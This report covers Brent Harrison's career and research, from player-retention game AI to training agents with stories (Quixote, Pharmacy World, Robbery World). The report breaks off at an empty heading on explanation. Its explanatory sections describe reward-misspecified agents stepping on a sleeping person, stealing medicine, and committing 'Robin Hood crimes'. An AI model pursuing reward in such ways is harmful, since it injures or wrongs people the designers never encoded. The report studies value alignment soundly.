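# Brent Harrison: career and research, from game AI to the University of Kentucky

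## Who is Brent Harrison?

Brent Harrison is a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky in Lexington. He works in artificial intelligence, mostly on programs that deal with people and so need some picture of how people behave and what they find acceptable. As a doctoral student at North Carolina State University, he used records of people's play to build video games that adjust themselves so that fewer players quit. He then spent three years at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), where he and Mark Riedl, a researcher in AI and storytelling, used stories to train agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment, such as a character in a simulated town. He has taught at Kentucky since 2017, where his research has included agents that learn social norms, and he has helped design the university's new degree in AI.

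Several researchers share his name, and databases that sort papers by author can mix them up. The Brent Harrison in this report has been affiliated with North Carolina State, then Georgia Tech, then the University of Kentucky in Lexington.

### Career

In a biographical sketch, Harrison (2020) lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Auburn University in 2008, followed by a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in 2014, both in the same field from North Carolina State. He doesn't mention a second Auburn degree from 2008, a BA in English, which is listed in the speaker biography for his April 2016 talk in Georgia Tech's *GVU Center Brown Bag Seminar Series*.

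His arrival at North Carolina State is harder to date, because the sketch gives only the years of his degrees. He was publishing by 2010, so he had probably started there by then. His dissertation, *Dynamically Adapting Games Using Vanity and Actionable Analytics to Increase Session-Level Retention* (Harrison, 2014), describes his doctoral work on keeping players in a game. He defended it on 29 May 2014 before a committee chaired by David Roberts. Two other members, Robert Young and Robert St. Amant, had supervised Riedl's doctorate and master's degree at the same university about ten years earlier. That may be how Harrison came to his next job, though it's only a guess.

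Mark Riedl's curriculum vitae lists Harrison as one of his postdoctoral fellows from fall 2014 to summer 2017, with "virtual characters" as the topic and ten publications. Harrison gives his own title for the same period as research scientist in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, and in 2016 he named his group as the Entertainment Intelligence Lab. There is no reason to think that the two titles describe different jobs.

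Harrison became an assistant professor of computer science in the University of Kentucky's College of Engineering on 1 August 2017, according to *Personnel Actions* (2017), a report to the university's trustees. His first appointment was to run until 30 June 2019. Assistant professor is the usual entry rank for American academics who hope for a permanent post, and he still held it when he wrote his 2020 sketch.

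Harrison was promoted to associate professor sometime between 2020 and October 2024. *New Artificial Intelligence Certificate now available for UK students* (2024) announced a short undergraduate programme in AI on 10 October 2024. In the computer science department's version of the announcement, the University of Kentucky called Harrison an associate professor and the director of the certificate. His papers don't narrow down the date of his promotion, since authors normally list their university but not their rank.

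The University of Kentucky's *Directory* also lists him as an associate professor. A local public radio story from August 2026, WEKU's *Two public Kentucky universities launch artificial intelligence degrees this fall* (2026), describes him as "professor of computer science", but this is very likely just the loose American use of "professor" for almost anyone who teaches at a university. A full professorship would be a further promotion, and the university's own pages show no sign of one.

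The same story gives his administrative job as director of undergraduate studies for computer science and AI. The University of Kentucky used nearly the same title for him, without the AI part, when it announced the new bachelor's degree. (In the directory, oddly, the title of director of undergraduate studies sits beside the name of a colleague, Neil Moore. The likeliest explanation is that one page is older than the other, and the dated radio story favours Harrison as the current holder.)

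### What he says he is trying to do

On his University of Kentucky profile page, Harrison describes the goal of his research as "AI and machine learning systems that can better understand and interact with humans". To do this, he wants to give them a better understanding of how people communicate and of their values and personalities. He lists his interests as artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomous agents, game design and computational storytelling, which means getting computers to produce or use stories.

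He had made the case at more length in the 2016 Georgia Tech talk, "Using Human Data to Improve AI-Human Interaction". People already talked to Siri and Cortana daily, he argued, and he expected self-driving cars and healthcare robots to follow. If machines were going to be in constant contact with people, they would need more information about human decisions, behaviour and preferences, which could come from the data people leave behind. One of his examples was his doctoral project, a system that used recordings of people playing video games to change the game and reduce "churn", the industry's word for customers leaving. The other was Quixote, which he and Riedl were then building to train agents with stories.

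The aim on his Kentucky profile is broad enough to cover a great deal of AI research, so it's only a rough guide to his daily work. But it does differ from his 2016 statement. Then, he spoke of behaviour and preferences, and presented Quixote as a way to make virtual agents act believably. The Kentucky profile includes values, which makes the aim more demanding, because an agent can be believable and still behave badly.

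### Some ideas the work rests on

Two of the terms in Harrison's work come from games research. A *player model* is a model, usually learned from recorded play, that predicts what a player will do or prefer. An *experience manager* is a program that changes a game during play to steer the player's experience. In a treasure-hunting game, for example, a player model built from thousands of earlier sessions might estimate a 60% chance that the current player will quit in the next five minutes. The experience manager responds by placing an easy treasure around the next corner. Because the manager relies on the model's estimate, a wrong estimate may lead it to spoil the game for someone who was enjoying the difficulty.

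The other terms come from *reinforcement learning*, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and the *reward function* is the rule that sets how much the agent gets for each action or state. A human designer normally writes this rule.

Take an agent in a maze. The designer gives it +10 for reaching the exit and −1 for every step, including the last one. Its total score for an attempt that ends at the exit is then

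score = 10 − (number of steps)

A four-step route scores 10 − 4 = 6, and a seven-step route scores 10 − 7 = 3. Nobody tells the agent which route is shorter, or that short routes are good, so at first it makes many poor moves. After each attempt it adjusts its estimates of how much reward tends to follow each move in each spot, and it increasingly picks the moves with the higher estimates. It settles on the four-step route after enough attempts, provided it keeps trying alternatives long enough to find that route.

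The numbers alone determine which route is best, which is both the appeal of the method and the trouble with it. If the designer forgets the cost per step, every route scores 10 and the agent has no reason to hurry. If the designer gets the sign wrong and gives +1 per step, the seven-step route scores 17 and the four-step route scores 14, so the best plan is to wander around the maze forever.

A careful designer would catch those mistakes. Bad behaviour is harder to prevent when the reward function is exactly what the designer intended. For example, a person might be asleep on the floor of the short corridor, so that the agent has to step on them to take the four-step route. The short route still scores 6 and the long one 3, because the reward function has no term for sleeping people, so the trained agent steps on the person every time. The designer can add a penalty for this, but it has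 to be big enough. A penalty of 2 leaves the short route at 4, which still beats 3, while a penalty of 4 lowers it to 2 and makes the agent go around.

*Value alignment* is the general problem of making an agent pursue only goals and behaviour that are good for people. In the maze, one extra number solves it. Outside the maze, the designer would need to foresee every situation that calls for manners, such as a sleeping person, a queue or a closed door that one ought to knock on, and choose a sensible penalty for each. People mostly don't learn manners from such a list, and they would struggle to write one. In much of his work since 2014, Harrison has tried to get this part of the reward from stories rather than the designer's foresight, since people have long used stories to record acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

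### How the publications changed

Two of Harrison's earliest papers, from 2010 and 2011, deal with Bayesian belief networks, which use probabilities to sort data into categories. In 2011 he also published at a conference on digital games and a workshop on narrative technology, and games soon became his main subject. Typical papers are *Creating Model-Based Adaptive Environments Using Game-Specific and Game-Independent Analytics* (2013) and *Analytics-Driven Dynamic Game Adaption for Player Retention in a 2-Dimensional Adventure Game* (2014). Because publication lags behind research, his games papers kept appearing after he moved to Georgia Tech. His survey of methods for predicting what players do in large online role-playing games came out in 2015, when he was already working for Riedl.

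Stories became prominent in Harrison's research in 2016, and explanation soon after. *Rationalization* (2017) is about getting an agent to explain its own behaviour in plain language. *Enter the Matrix*, from the same year, is an AI safety paper about autonomous systems that people can safely interrupt, a very different subject from keeping people playing an adventure game.

The 2020 sketch lists thirteen distinct papers from 2018 to 2020, a good cross-section of what came next, and none is about predicting players. Three are about generating stories, one of those from images. Another is about producing spoken-style commentary for videos of people playing games, so games still appear, but as material for language. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) continues the work on explanation, and in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2018) Harrison, Upol Ehsan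 and Riedl used language to help an agent decide what to try. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), which Harrison wrote with Md Sultan Al Nahian, Spencer Frazier and Riedl, fits the later research aim best, and its subtitle mentions value alignment. Harrison also co-led a project on the same theme, funded by the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science. The norms paper shows that Harrison and Riedl kept working together after Harrison left the job in Atlanta.

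Harrison's other six papers of the thirteen cover a wider range of topics. Two are about how groups of agents can sort themselves into pairs or teams without central control. The other four are about finding useful sub-tasks for reinforcement learning by mining data, placing advertisements in social networks, summarising data for analysts, and a family of enzymes that break down cellulose. The enzyme paper does not fit a steady progression in his research from players to norms.

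The order of the names probably explains part of this. Harrison is the first author of only one of the thirteen papers and the last author of seven, and in computer science the last place usually goes to the supervisor. The list from 2017 on therefore reflects his students' and colleagues' interests as well as his own. For example, Kshitija Taywade is the first author of the papers on groups of agents, and Judy Goldsmith, a senior colleague in Harrison's department, is a co-author.

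In 2022 Harrison returned to game AI with a conference paper, *Using Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models in an Experience Managed Environment*. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a simple relative of reinforcement learning in which a program chooses among several options with unknown rewards. It has to balance trying them all against sticking with the one that has worked best so far. The aim here was to keep a player model up to date while the game was running.

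## How did his doctoral work use game data to keep players playing?

A year before he finished his doctorate, Harrison (2013) planned in *Creating Model-Based Adaptive Environments Using Game-Specific and Game-Independent Analytics* to defend the claim that an experience manager using a player model can measurably change a player's behaviour. He claimed that this would in turn make the player more engaged or more intrinsically motivated, meaning that they play for enjoyment rather than an outside reward. He also wanted to do this "without the need for time-intensive hand authoring". Some older systems sorted players into types that a designer had defined in advance, such as fighters and storytellers, and Harrison argued that this relied on imperfect knowledge and could produce poor models.

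He asked three questions. What techniques can build a model of player behaviour from data? How can a program use that model to alter a game in real time and get the response the designer wants? Do the alterations get that response, both in what players do and in how motivated and engaged they are? He planned to use two test games: Scrabblesque, a simple imitation of the board game Scrabble, and Sidequest: The Game, a more complicated adventure game.

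The title of Harrison's 2014 dissertation refers to increasing session-level retention, a narrower goal than the 2013 claim. Session-level retention is the share of players who finish a single game session rather than quit. Retention is much easier to measure than engagement, which requires a questionnaire.

Harrison's adviser, David Roberts, co-wrote the game studies described below. Roberts's NC State page, *David Roberts*, lists his main interest as using computation to understand how people and animals behave. Roberts earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech, where Harrison went next. Harrison's dissertation committee also included James Lester and, from outside the university, the games researcher Magy Seif El-Nasr.

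### Learning what players will do

Harrison and Roberts started with World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game far bigger than either of the test games. According to NC State's 2011 press release *What Gamers Want*, they collected data on 14,000 players. Players earn badges, or "achievements", for reaching particular goals. The researchers looked for groups of badges that tended to go together, so that a player with four badges from a group of seven would probably earn the other three. Some of the links were ones a designer would not have guessed, such as the link between skill in unarmed combat and travelling the world. Harrison said the method was up to 80% accurate, and suggested that designers could use it to guide players to content that suited them.

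*A Survey and Analysis of Techniques for Player Behavior Prediction* (Harrison, Ware and colleagues, 2014) later described the study in more detail. They built the model from 7,490 characters and 1,289 achievements, then tested it on 100 characters it had not seen. They don't explain why these numbers differ from the press release's 14,000 players. The program predicted the rest of a group only when its estimated probability passed a threshold of 60%, 70% or 80%. It beat random guessing at all three thresholds, but random guessing is easy to beat. Comparing it with a program that always predicted the most common achievements would have been a better test.

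The predictions were much more accurate than complete, so the program missed many of the badges that players went on to earn. According to the survey, this is acceptable because pushing players towards things they don't want to do is often worse than suggesting nothing. Speed was a more practical problem, because online games add new content all the time and the program took about two days to compare 830,116 pairs of achievements and then search for groups.

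In *When Players Quit (Playing Scrabble)*, Harrison and Roberts (2012) studied how to tell when a player is about to quit the game Scrabblesque. They examined five numerical features of play and used a naive Bayes model to find sequences that tended to come before a player quit. Such a model starts with the overall share of players who quit and adjusts it for each piece of evidence.

To take invented numbers, suppose half of all players quit, and that long pauses occur in 40% of quitters' games but only 10% of finishers' games. After a long pause, the chance that this player will quit is

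(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

or 80%. If the player also has a low score, the model multiplies in the corresponding figures for low scores, as if pauses and scores had nothing to do with each other among quitters or among finishers. That assumption is the "naive" part. It is often false, but it lets a model get by with much less data.

Harrison and Roberts found several sequences that accurately predicted quitting, and one way of transforming the features that notably improved the predictions. By 2013 Harrison had added an experience manager to Scrabblesque so that fewer games would end early. He reported early results in which people played differently and were more engaged and motivated.

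### Steering players in Sidequest

Harrison and Roberts (2014), in *Analytics-Driven Dynamic Game Adaption for Player Retention in a 2-Dimensional Adventure Game*, then tried the same idea in Sidequest. Players walk a hero around a small world and take on quests from its inhabitants, such as killing some enemies, talking to somebody in another area or solving a riddle. The game has three stages with ten quests each. Players must complete three quests to pass a stage, so a full game takes nine quests and about 25 minutes. They can reject a quest, or abandon one by accepting another.

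The method depends on distinguishing two kinds of measurement. *Vanity analytics* predict behaviour well, but the game cannot set them directly. One example is the number of quests a player has completed, since the game can't complete quests for the player. The game can set *actionable analytics*, such as the position of health packs in a shooting game, but these tend to predict behaviour poorly. To reduce quitting, a program therefore has to use vanity analytics to predict what players will do and actionable analytics to change it.

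For prediction, Harrison and Roberts reduced everything a player did to four events: accepting, rejecting, abandoning or completing a quest. They ignored which quest it was, because tracking all 30 would have required far more data. They then estimated the chance of quitting from the current stage and the player's last two events:

P(quit | stage, events) = P(stage | quit) × P(events | quit) × P(quit) / P(stage, events)

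This is the same kind of calculation as in the Scrabblesque example. If the result was higher than the starting chance that a player would quit, they counted that pair of events as a warning.

Their data came from 266 games people had played online, 125 of them unfinished. Players who went on to quit spent 47.0% of the game in a warning state, meaning that their last two events were a pair that goes with quitting, against 22.2% for those who finished. Using the last three events gave a slightly smaller gap, so they kept two. They seem to have measured the gap on the same games they had used to pick the warnings, so some gap was bound to appear, and the result is less impressive than it looks.

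The next step was to decide how players ought to behave instead. From the warning pairs, Harrison and Roberts generated a target pattern of behaviour for each stage, using a random sampling method. The pattern says how often each event should follow each other event. For stage two it looked like this:

| Last event | Next: accept | Next: reject | Next: abandon | Next: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
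| Accept | 3% | 33% | 0% | 64% |
| Reject | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experience manager draws a sequence from this table, starting with an accepted quest and ending with a completed one. In 64% of cases the sequence is "accept, complete". In 33% of cases a rejection follows the acceptance, and a rejection always leads to a completion, so the sequence is "accept, reject, complete". In the other 3% the player accepts a different quest and the draw continues from there.

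Suppose the manager has drawn "accept, reject, complete", and the player walks onto a screen with five characters who hand out quests. The manager can't move these characters, but it can choose which quest each of them offers. So it has to find one quest that this player will probably accept and complete, and another that they will probably reject.

The manager scores each recorded game by how many quest events it shares with the current one. For example, if both players accepted quest 1 and rejected quest 7, that counts as two. It then takes the five most similar games, a number that Harrison and Roberts say they chose arbitrarily, and checks what those players did with quests the current player hasn't touched yet. The quest they completed most often goes to the character nearest the player, and the one they rejected most often goes to the next nearest. The manager continues this way until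 all five characters have a quest to offer. The actionable analytic is the distance from the player to each quest, and Harrison and Roberts hope that players will deal with the closest quests first.

The matching must be rough at the start of a game, when the player has done almost nothing that could resemble anyone else's play.

### Did it keep them playing?

In the ordinary version of Sidequest, which assigned quests at random, players left 125 of 266 games unfinished (47.0%). In the adaptive version they left 47 of 138 unfinished (34.1%), so session-level retention rose from 53.0% to 65.9%. Harrison and Roberts report a p-value of 0.015, which means that if the two versions were equally good at keeping players, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, with a rough calculation from the counts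 giving a 95% range of about 3 to 23 percentage points.

They also checked whether players had moved towards the target pattern, using a measure of distance that is zero when two patterns are identical.

| Stage | Distance from target, ordinary | Distance from target, adaptive | Quit, ordinary | Quit, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 7.2% | 6.6% |
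| 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.0% |

In stage two, the adaptive version fitted the target slightly worse than the ordinary one. Harrison and Roberts suggest that the target for that stage was too complicated, with four peaks where the other two had two each. The quitting rate also hardly changed in stage two, as one would expect if the shift in behaviour kept people playing, but three stages are little evidence of a pattern.

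The bigger problem is that Harrison and Roberts tested the versions one after the other. Everybody in the first round of data collection got the ordinary game and everybody in the second got the adaptive one, so nobody was assigned at random. The quitting rate could have fallen without the experience manager if the second group was more patient, included more keen gamers, or was less busy that week. The p-value doesn't rule this out, because it only accounts for chance differences between groups that are otherwise alike.

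Some of this was unavoidable, since Harrison and Roberts needed the first round to build the model. But they could have run the ordinary game again alongside the adaptive one and assigned players at random to one or the other. In his 2013 plan, Harrison had described a classic experiment comparing the game with and without the experience manager. The 2014 comparison is weaker than that, and he and Roberts call their evidence that the change in behaviour reduced quitting "not definitive".

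Even randomly assigning players to versions would not have shown why the adaptive version worked. The manager often takes a quest that similar players have finished and places it right next to the player, so people may stay simply because the game keeps offering them quests they like. In that case, the target pattern could be unnecessary. Testing a version that always places the most promising quest nearest, and never tries to provoke a rejection, could show whether it is.

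Provoking players to reject quests is the oddest part of the method. Players who turn down one quest and then finish another may be those who read the descriptions and know what they want, and they would tend to stay anyway. Getting an impatient player to turn down a quest wouldn't make that player more patient.

### Who benefits when players stay?

Harrison and Roberts explain that the industry cares about retention because casual games make almost all their money from advertisements and in-game purchases. Many of these games offer more content for sale only after a player has completed everything available. A program that keeps people playing might therefore benefit the company at the player's expense. *Data-Driven Game Development* (Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman, 2020) discusses the ethical concerns of using player data to make design decisions. Seif El-Nasr had served on Harrison's committee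 six years earlier.

*An Analytic and Psychometric Evaluation of Dynamic Game Adaption* (2015), a journal article from the doctoral project, covers both Scrabblesque and Sidequest. Players quit the adaptive version of each game significantly less often, and they also reported higher intrinsic motivation and engagement. This is the project's best evidence that the experience manager wasn't trapping people in a game they didn't enjoy, because that would probably have lowered at least their motivation scores.

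This is decent evidence that the adaptive games were no worse to play. It is weaker evidence that longer play is good for people, since players can be fully engaged in a game and later regret the time they spent on it. It is also hard to get questionnaires back from players who quit, whose answers would be the most useful. However, Sidequest ends after nine quests, so success meant finishing a short game rather than playing indefinitely.

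*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a commercial system with a more worrying goal, which was to maximise the total number of rounds a person plays. The researchers, who worked at the games company Electronic Arts, did this by adjusting the game's difficulty. They chose that goal partly so that the program would not make the game too easy and rush players to the end. In A/B experiments, which compare two versions on separate groups of players, they found up to 9% more engagement with a neutral effect on revenue. They also say it is preferable for players not to notice the adjustments, but players can't object to adjustments they don't know about.

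### Early work on stories

Harrison also co-wrote two papers about conflict in stories. Stephen Ware, then also at North Carolina State, led both, and Robert Young and Roberts were the other authors. *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level* (Ware, Young and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that plans stories in which conflict can arise, while events still follow from one another and the characters stay believable.

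*Four Quantitative Metrics Describing Narrative Conflict*, by Ware, Young and colleagues, tests formulas for four properties of a conflict. One of them, "balance", is one side's chance of success divided by the sum of both sides' chances, so a hero with a 20% chance against a villain with a 60% chance has a balance of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Thirty readers ranked four short stories about a struggle with a sorcerer on each property. The formula's ranking matched the readers' answers better than any other possible ranking for three properties: balance, how close the opponents are to each other, and how much better or worse off the conflict leaves a character. For intensity, meaning how much is at stake, the formula's ranking came fifth out of the 24 possible, but readers also agreed with one another least on this property.

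## How did he and Mark Riedl train agents with stories at Georgia Tech?

Harrison's first papers from Georgia Tech were still about games. His doctoral work had relied on recordings of real players. In 2015, Zook, Harrison and Riedl used programs instead in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis*, so that a designer could look for flaws in a game before paying anyone to test it. Each program chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations of the game, mostly at random, and favouring moves that tend to lead to wins. More continuations mean better play, so their number can represent a player's skill. In Scrabble, the weak player played out 50 continuations and the strong one 1,250.

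They simulated 100 games for each pairing of players. Scrabble was balanced, but in Cardonomicon, a card game they designed, the second player won well under half the time, whatever the two players' skill. The simulated players differ only in how much they search, so even the weak Scrabble player can draw on every word in the dictionary, unlike weak human players.

*Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative* brought stories into this work the same year. Matthew Guzdial led the paper, working with Harrison, Riedl and Boyang Li, who had led the earlier work on learning from stories. It presented Scheherazade-IF, a program that makes text games about familiar situations, such as a date at the cinema or a bank robbery. Normally a designer would have to write down everything that can happen in the game. Instead, anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks,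 write short stories about how the situation usually goes, and the program turns them into a *plot graph*.

A plot graph is a compact description of many stories about one situation. It lists the events, the order they must happen in, and the pairs of events that exclude each other. To build one, the program groups sentences with similar meanings into a single event. It puts one event before another if that is their usual order in the stories, and marks two events as exclusive if stories that include one tend not to include the other. For example, if John meets Sally at the cinema, he shouldn't drive her home, because she presumably came in her own car.

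Guzdial and his co-authors tested the result on 120 people, split equally between games using the learned graph, a version that Guzdial had corrected by hand, and a random one. Players marked the events that made no sense. In the robbery, the median was 3 errors for both the learned and the corrected graph, against 12.5 for the random one. The date went worse, with 10 errors for the learned graph, 3 for the corrected one and 18.5 for the random one. The learned graph had therefore covered

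(18.5 − 10) / (18.5 − 3) = 54.8%

of the distance from random to human quality. Most of the trouble was at the start, because some workers had begun their stories at home and others at the cinema. A player could meet Sally at the cinema and then have to drive to her house. Leaving out the first four events raised the figure to 83.3%.

### The case for stories

A plot graph records what people expect to happen in a situation. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), written by Riedl as first author with Harrison, proposed using this knowledge to make agents behave well. They argued that an agent has to learn what value alignment requires because programmers can't list all of it. They hypothesized that a program able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values.

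The hypothesis is the weak point, because storytellers leave out what seems too obvious to mention. For example, a story about a trip to the pharmacy won't say that the customer didn't push other customers over. A program that learns from such stories has to treat anything they leave out as unwelcome, or at least not worth doing.

Harrison gave a more practical reason for using stories in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, a report by the Atlanta radio station WABE. Most earlier systems learned from people demonstrating a behaviour. Harrison said it would take a great deal of demonstration or criticism to teach values that way, whereas stories are "plentiful" and full of information about what people find important. Riedl talked more about culture in the same report, and hoped to "bootstrap morals and ethics" by reverse-engineering the values of the people who write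 stories.

### How Quixote works

Quixote is the system that Harrison and Riedl built to turn a set of stories into a reward function. Suppose people's stories about fetching medicine contain three events: getting a prescription, withdrawing money and buying the medicine. Buying has to come last, but the first two can come in either order. The plot graph therefore allows two stories:

- prescription, money, medicine
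- money, prescription, medicine

Quixote next arranges these in a *trajectory tree*, in which each path from root to leaf is one acceptable story. This tree has two branches, and both end with "buy the medicine". Repeating the event is useful because the agent's position in the tree then records everything it has done so far.

While the agent explores its world, Quixote tracks the agent's position in the tree and rewards only actions that lead to a next event. An agent that has already withdrawn money gets a reward for obtaining a prescription, but not for withdrawing money again. Without the tree, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could walk in and out of it forever. Training takes longer with the tree, since the agent has to explore every branch.

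The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, which fills in the details the stories leave out. A storyteller who writes "John went to the bank" doesn't know the map, so the agent has to find the way by trial and error. Harrison and Riedl treat the stories as a space of acceptable behaviour. The agent learns whichever path through that space earns the most reward in its world, so it doesn't have to reproduce every story.

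### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried this in Pharmacy World, a small town on a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind. Weak medicine requires only money, but strong medicine also requires a prescription. To get one, the agent needs an examination, which fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal, and one rewarded only for bringing home the strong medicine would tend to do so because stealing takes the fewest moves.

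The plot graph has 13 events, which can be combined into 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. The reward for each event in the tree is a base of 10 multiplied by the share of stories that contain it, so an event in every story is worth 10 and an event in 40% of them is worth 4. Everything else has a reward of -1.

This discourages theft. In an example with invented numbers, a robbery takes 10 moves, and only the first, leaving the house, is part of an acceptable story. The agent earns 10 points for that move and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of 1. An honest trip takes 30 moves. Eight of them advance the story and earn 8 points each on average, while the other 22 lose 1 point each, for a total of 42. The agent therefore chooses the honest trip, even though it is longer.

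After 200,000 practice attempts, the agent had learned to go to the clinic for an examination and then to the bank for money. What it did next depended on the examinations:

- If the first succeeded (a 75% chance), it bought the strong medicine and went home.
- If the first failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that worked (a further 19%, assuming that the two examinations are independent), it bought the strong medicine.
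- If both failed (the remaining 6%), it bought the weak medicine.

The agent never stole, but Harrison and Riedl had built the plot graph and matched its events to the game by hand, without using crowdsourced stories. The experiment therefore tests only the second half of Quixote, from plot graph to behaviour. They also chose the base reward of 10 because it worked. In a sense, a designer still wrote the good behaviour into the reward function, though in a more convenient form than a list of penalties. Harrison and Riedl don't report training a comparison agent without the stories, so it is only a prediction, though a very plausible one, that such an agent would steal.

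### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl (2016) added the missing half that October in *Learning From Stories*, again with Harrison as first author. Robbery World contains John the robber, Sally the bank teller and the police, with 97 possible actions between them. The input was 60 stories that Mechanical Turk workers wrote about how a bank robbery would go. Li and colleagues had collected the stories for an earlier project, asking for simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. Automatic clean-up of the stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them the same events in slightly different orders.

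The hard part is working out which event in the stories corresponds to which action in the game. Quixote converts every sentence, and the label of every action, into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It then calculates how similar each sentence in an event is to the action's label and takes the average:

similarity(event, action) = (1/n) × (sum of the similarities of the event's n sentences to the action)

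If an event has three sentences that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for similarity to "John shows Sally the gun", the average is about 0.77. Quixote counts this as a match if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8. It deletes events that match no action. An action that advances the plot gets a reward of 2 times its average similarity, here about 1.53, and every other action gets a reward of -1.

Harrison and Riedl first trained the characters without stories. With a reward for reaching any ending, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. With a reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left, without dealing with Sally at all. Neither resembles the robberies in the stories. When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, the characters did act out one of the plots. With automatic matching, the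 result depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in tree | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the hand-matched version |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally the gun in place of many other events |

At a threshold of 0.8, the police dropped out because none of their actions was similar enough to the sentences about them. At 0.7, Quixote failed to match Sally taking the money from the register, but the characters learned that step anyway, presumably because she can't hand over money she doesn't have. At 0.6, it accepted matches that made no sense. For instance, no action in the game corresponds to "John sees Sally", but some action scored above 0.6, so Quixote rewarded it.

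Harrison and Riedl call behaviour "consistent" if it corresponds to a plot that was used in training. All the versions trained with stories met this definition, including the one at 0.6, which they admit most people would find unnatural. Consistency is therefore a poor test of whether the characters act believably. It mainly shows that the agent does what earns the reward, and a bad match makes the reward itself wrong. Asking people to watch the robberies and rate them would have been more informative.

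### Does Quixote teach values or a script?

In Pharmacy World an agent learns to pay for its medicine, and in Robbery World the same method teaches characters to hold up a bank. The method was working as intended in both, because the workers had been asked to write about robberies for the second. It rewards whatever people say normally happens, so the behaviour is only as good as the situation they describe.

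Quixote can even lose the moral of a story. One of the workers' stories ends with John's arrest and conviction, which a human reader could take as a warning. Under Quixote's rules, an arrest that advances the plot earns a reward, just as showing the gun does. Riedl said on the American radio programme Science Friday (transcript, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, 2016) that an agent should "in theory" be able to learn from villains' bad ends that some behaviour leads to bad outcomes. Neither experiment tests this.

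So "conformity to a script" seems the fairer description. Riedl came close to saying so in a comment on *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*: Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal", and "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. Knowing the script is most of what it takes to behave well in a queue, but relying on one is a serious limit when something happens that no story covers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* reported that the system worked best on jobs very similar to its stories.

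The two papers that Harrison led also make weaker claims about values than the paper that Riedl led. They are mainly about believable behaviour and helping people who can't program to train agents, and the Pharmacy World paper mentions learning "complex sociocultural values" only as a future possibility.

Riedl later reported behavior that would go beyond following a script. According to Keats, in *Designing a Moral Machine*, he said that the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time and had worked out how to commit "Robin Hood crimes", stealing medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. Keats doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the agent had a sense of priorities or just stole whenever it couldn't get the medicine honestly. Iriarte (2016), in *Stories are part of the curriculum for artificial intelligence robots*, also gives a 90% success rate, over about 500,000 simulations.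 The Pharmacy World and Robbery World papers contain no such rate, so it's unclear what counted as a success.

### Objections and Riedl's replies

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that stories may not be detailed enough for sophisticated behaviour such as driving. Quixote partially addresses this by having the agent learn the steps between events through trial and error. This works well for a trip to the pharmacy, because the agent's route through the street grid rarely matters. In driving, though, nearly everything that matters morally happens between the events, and a story that says only "John drove to work" leaves out details such as how close he came to a cyclist.

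Wu and Lin's agent instead learns from records of ordinary behaviour, on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time. It receives a penalty when it favours an action that people almost never take in the same situation, and a bonus for actions that people strongly favour. In one test, a robot fetching milk learned to avoid stepping on babies and to comfort the crying ones. Such records supply the detail that stories lack. However, Wu and Lin generated their "human" data with a program that followed ethical rules most of the time, so they too avoided the difficulty of learning from real people.

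The press mostly liked Quixote. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) said children's stories could teach robots right from wrong. The actual stories were much plainer. Riedl described them on Science Friday as "really kind of procedures", such as John walking to the bank and standing in line, and said the research was at a very early stage. Georgia Tech's press release was also fairly restrained near the end, where Riedl calls the technique a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning and best for robots with a limited purpose.

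Ira Flatow, the presenter of Science Friday, objected that a machine watching television would conclude that life is all about shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most common patterns, and that antiheroes are a small minority in the stories a society produces. This is only partly convincing. Fiction is about trouble, so violence is far more common in it than in life, and plenty of ordinary heroes are violent too. Riedl argued more convincingly that simple stories told specially for the machine tend to describe the proper way of doing things.

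When Flatow suggested that the researchers were putting their own values into the robot, Riedl said that the values would come from "whomever we choose to tell the stories". This turns the problem of choosing values into one of choosing storytellers. Riedl has also warned against cherry-picking stories, according to Science Friday's teaching materials, because this could accidentally reinforce behaviour. His long-term plan was to use a whole culture's stories, but in the experiments with Harrison, the researchers either wrote the plot graph themselves or used stories on a set topic with set characters.

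Iriarte raised a funnier objection, which is that Don Quixote is a man who loses touch with reality by reading too many stories.

### Getting an agent to explain itself

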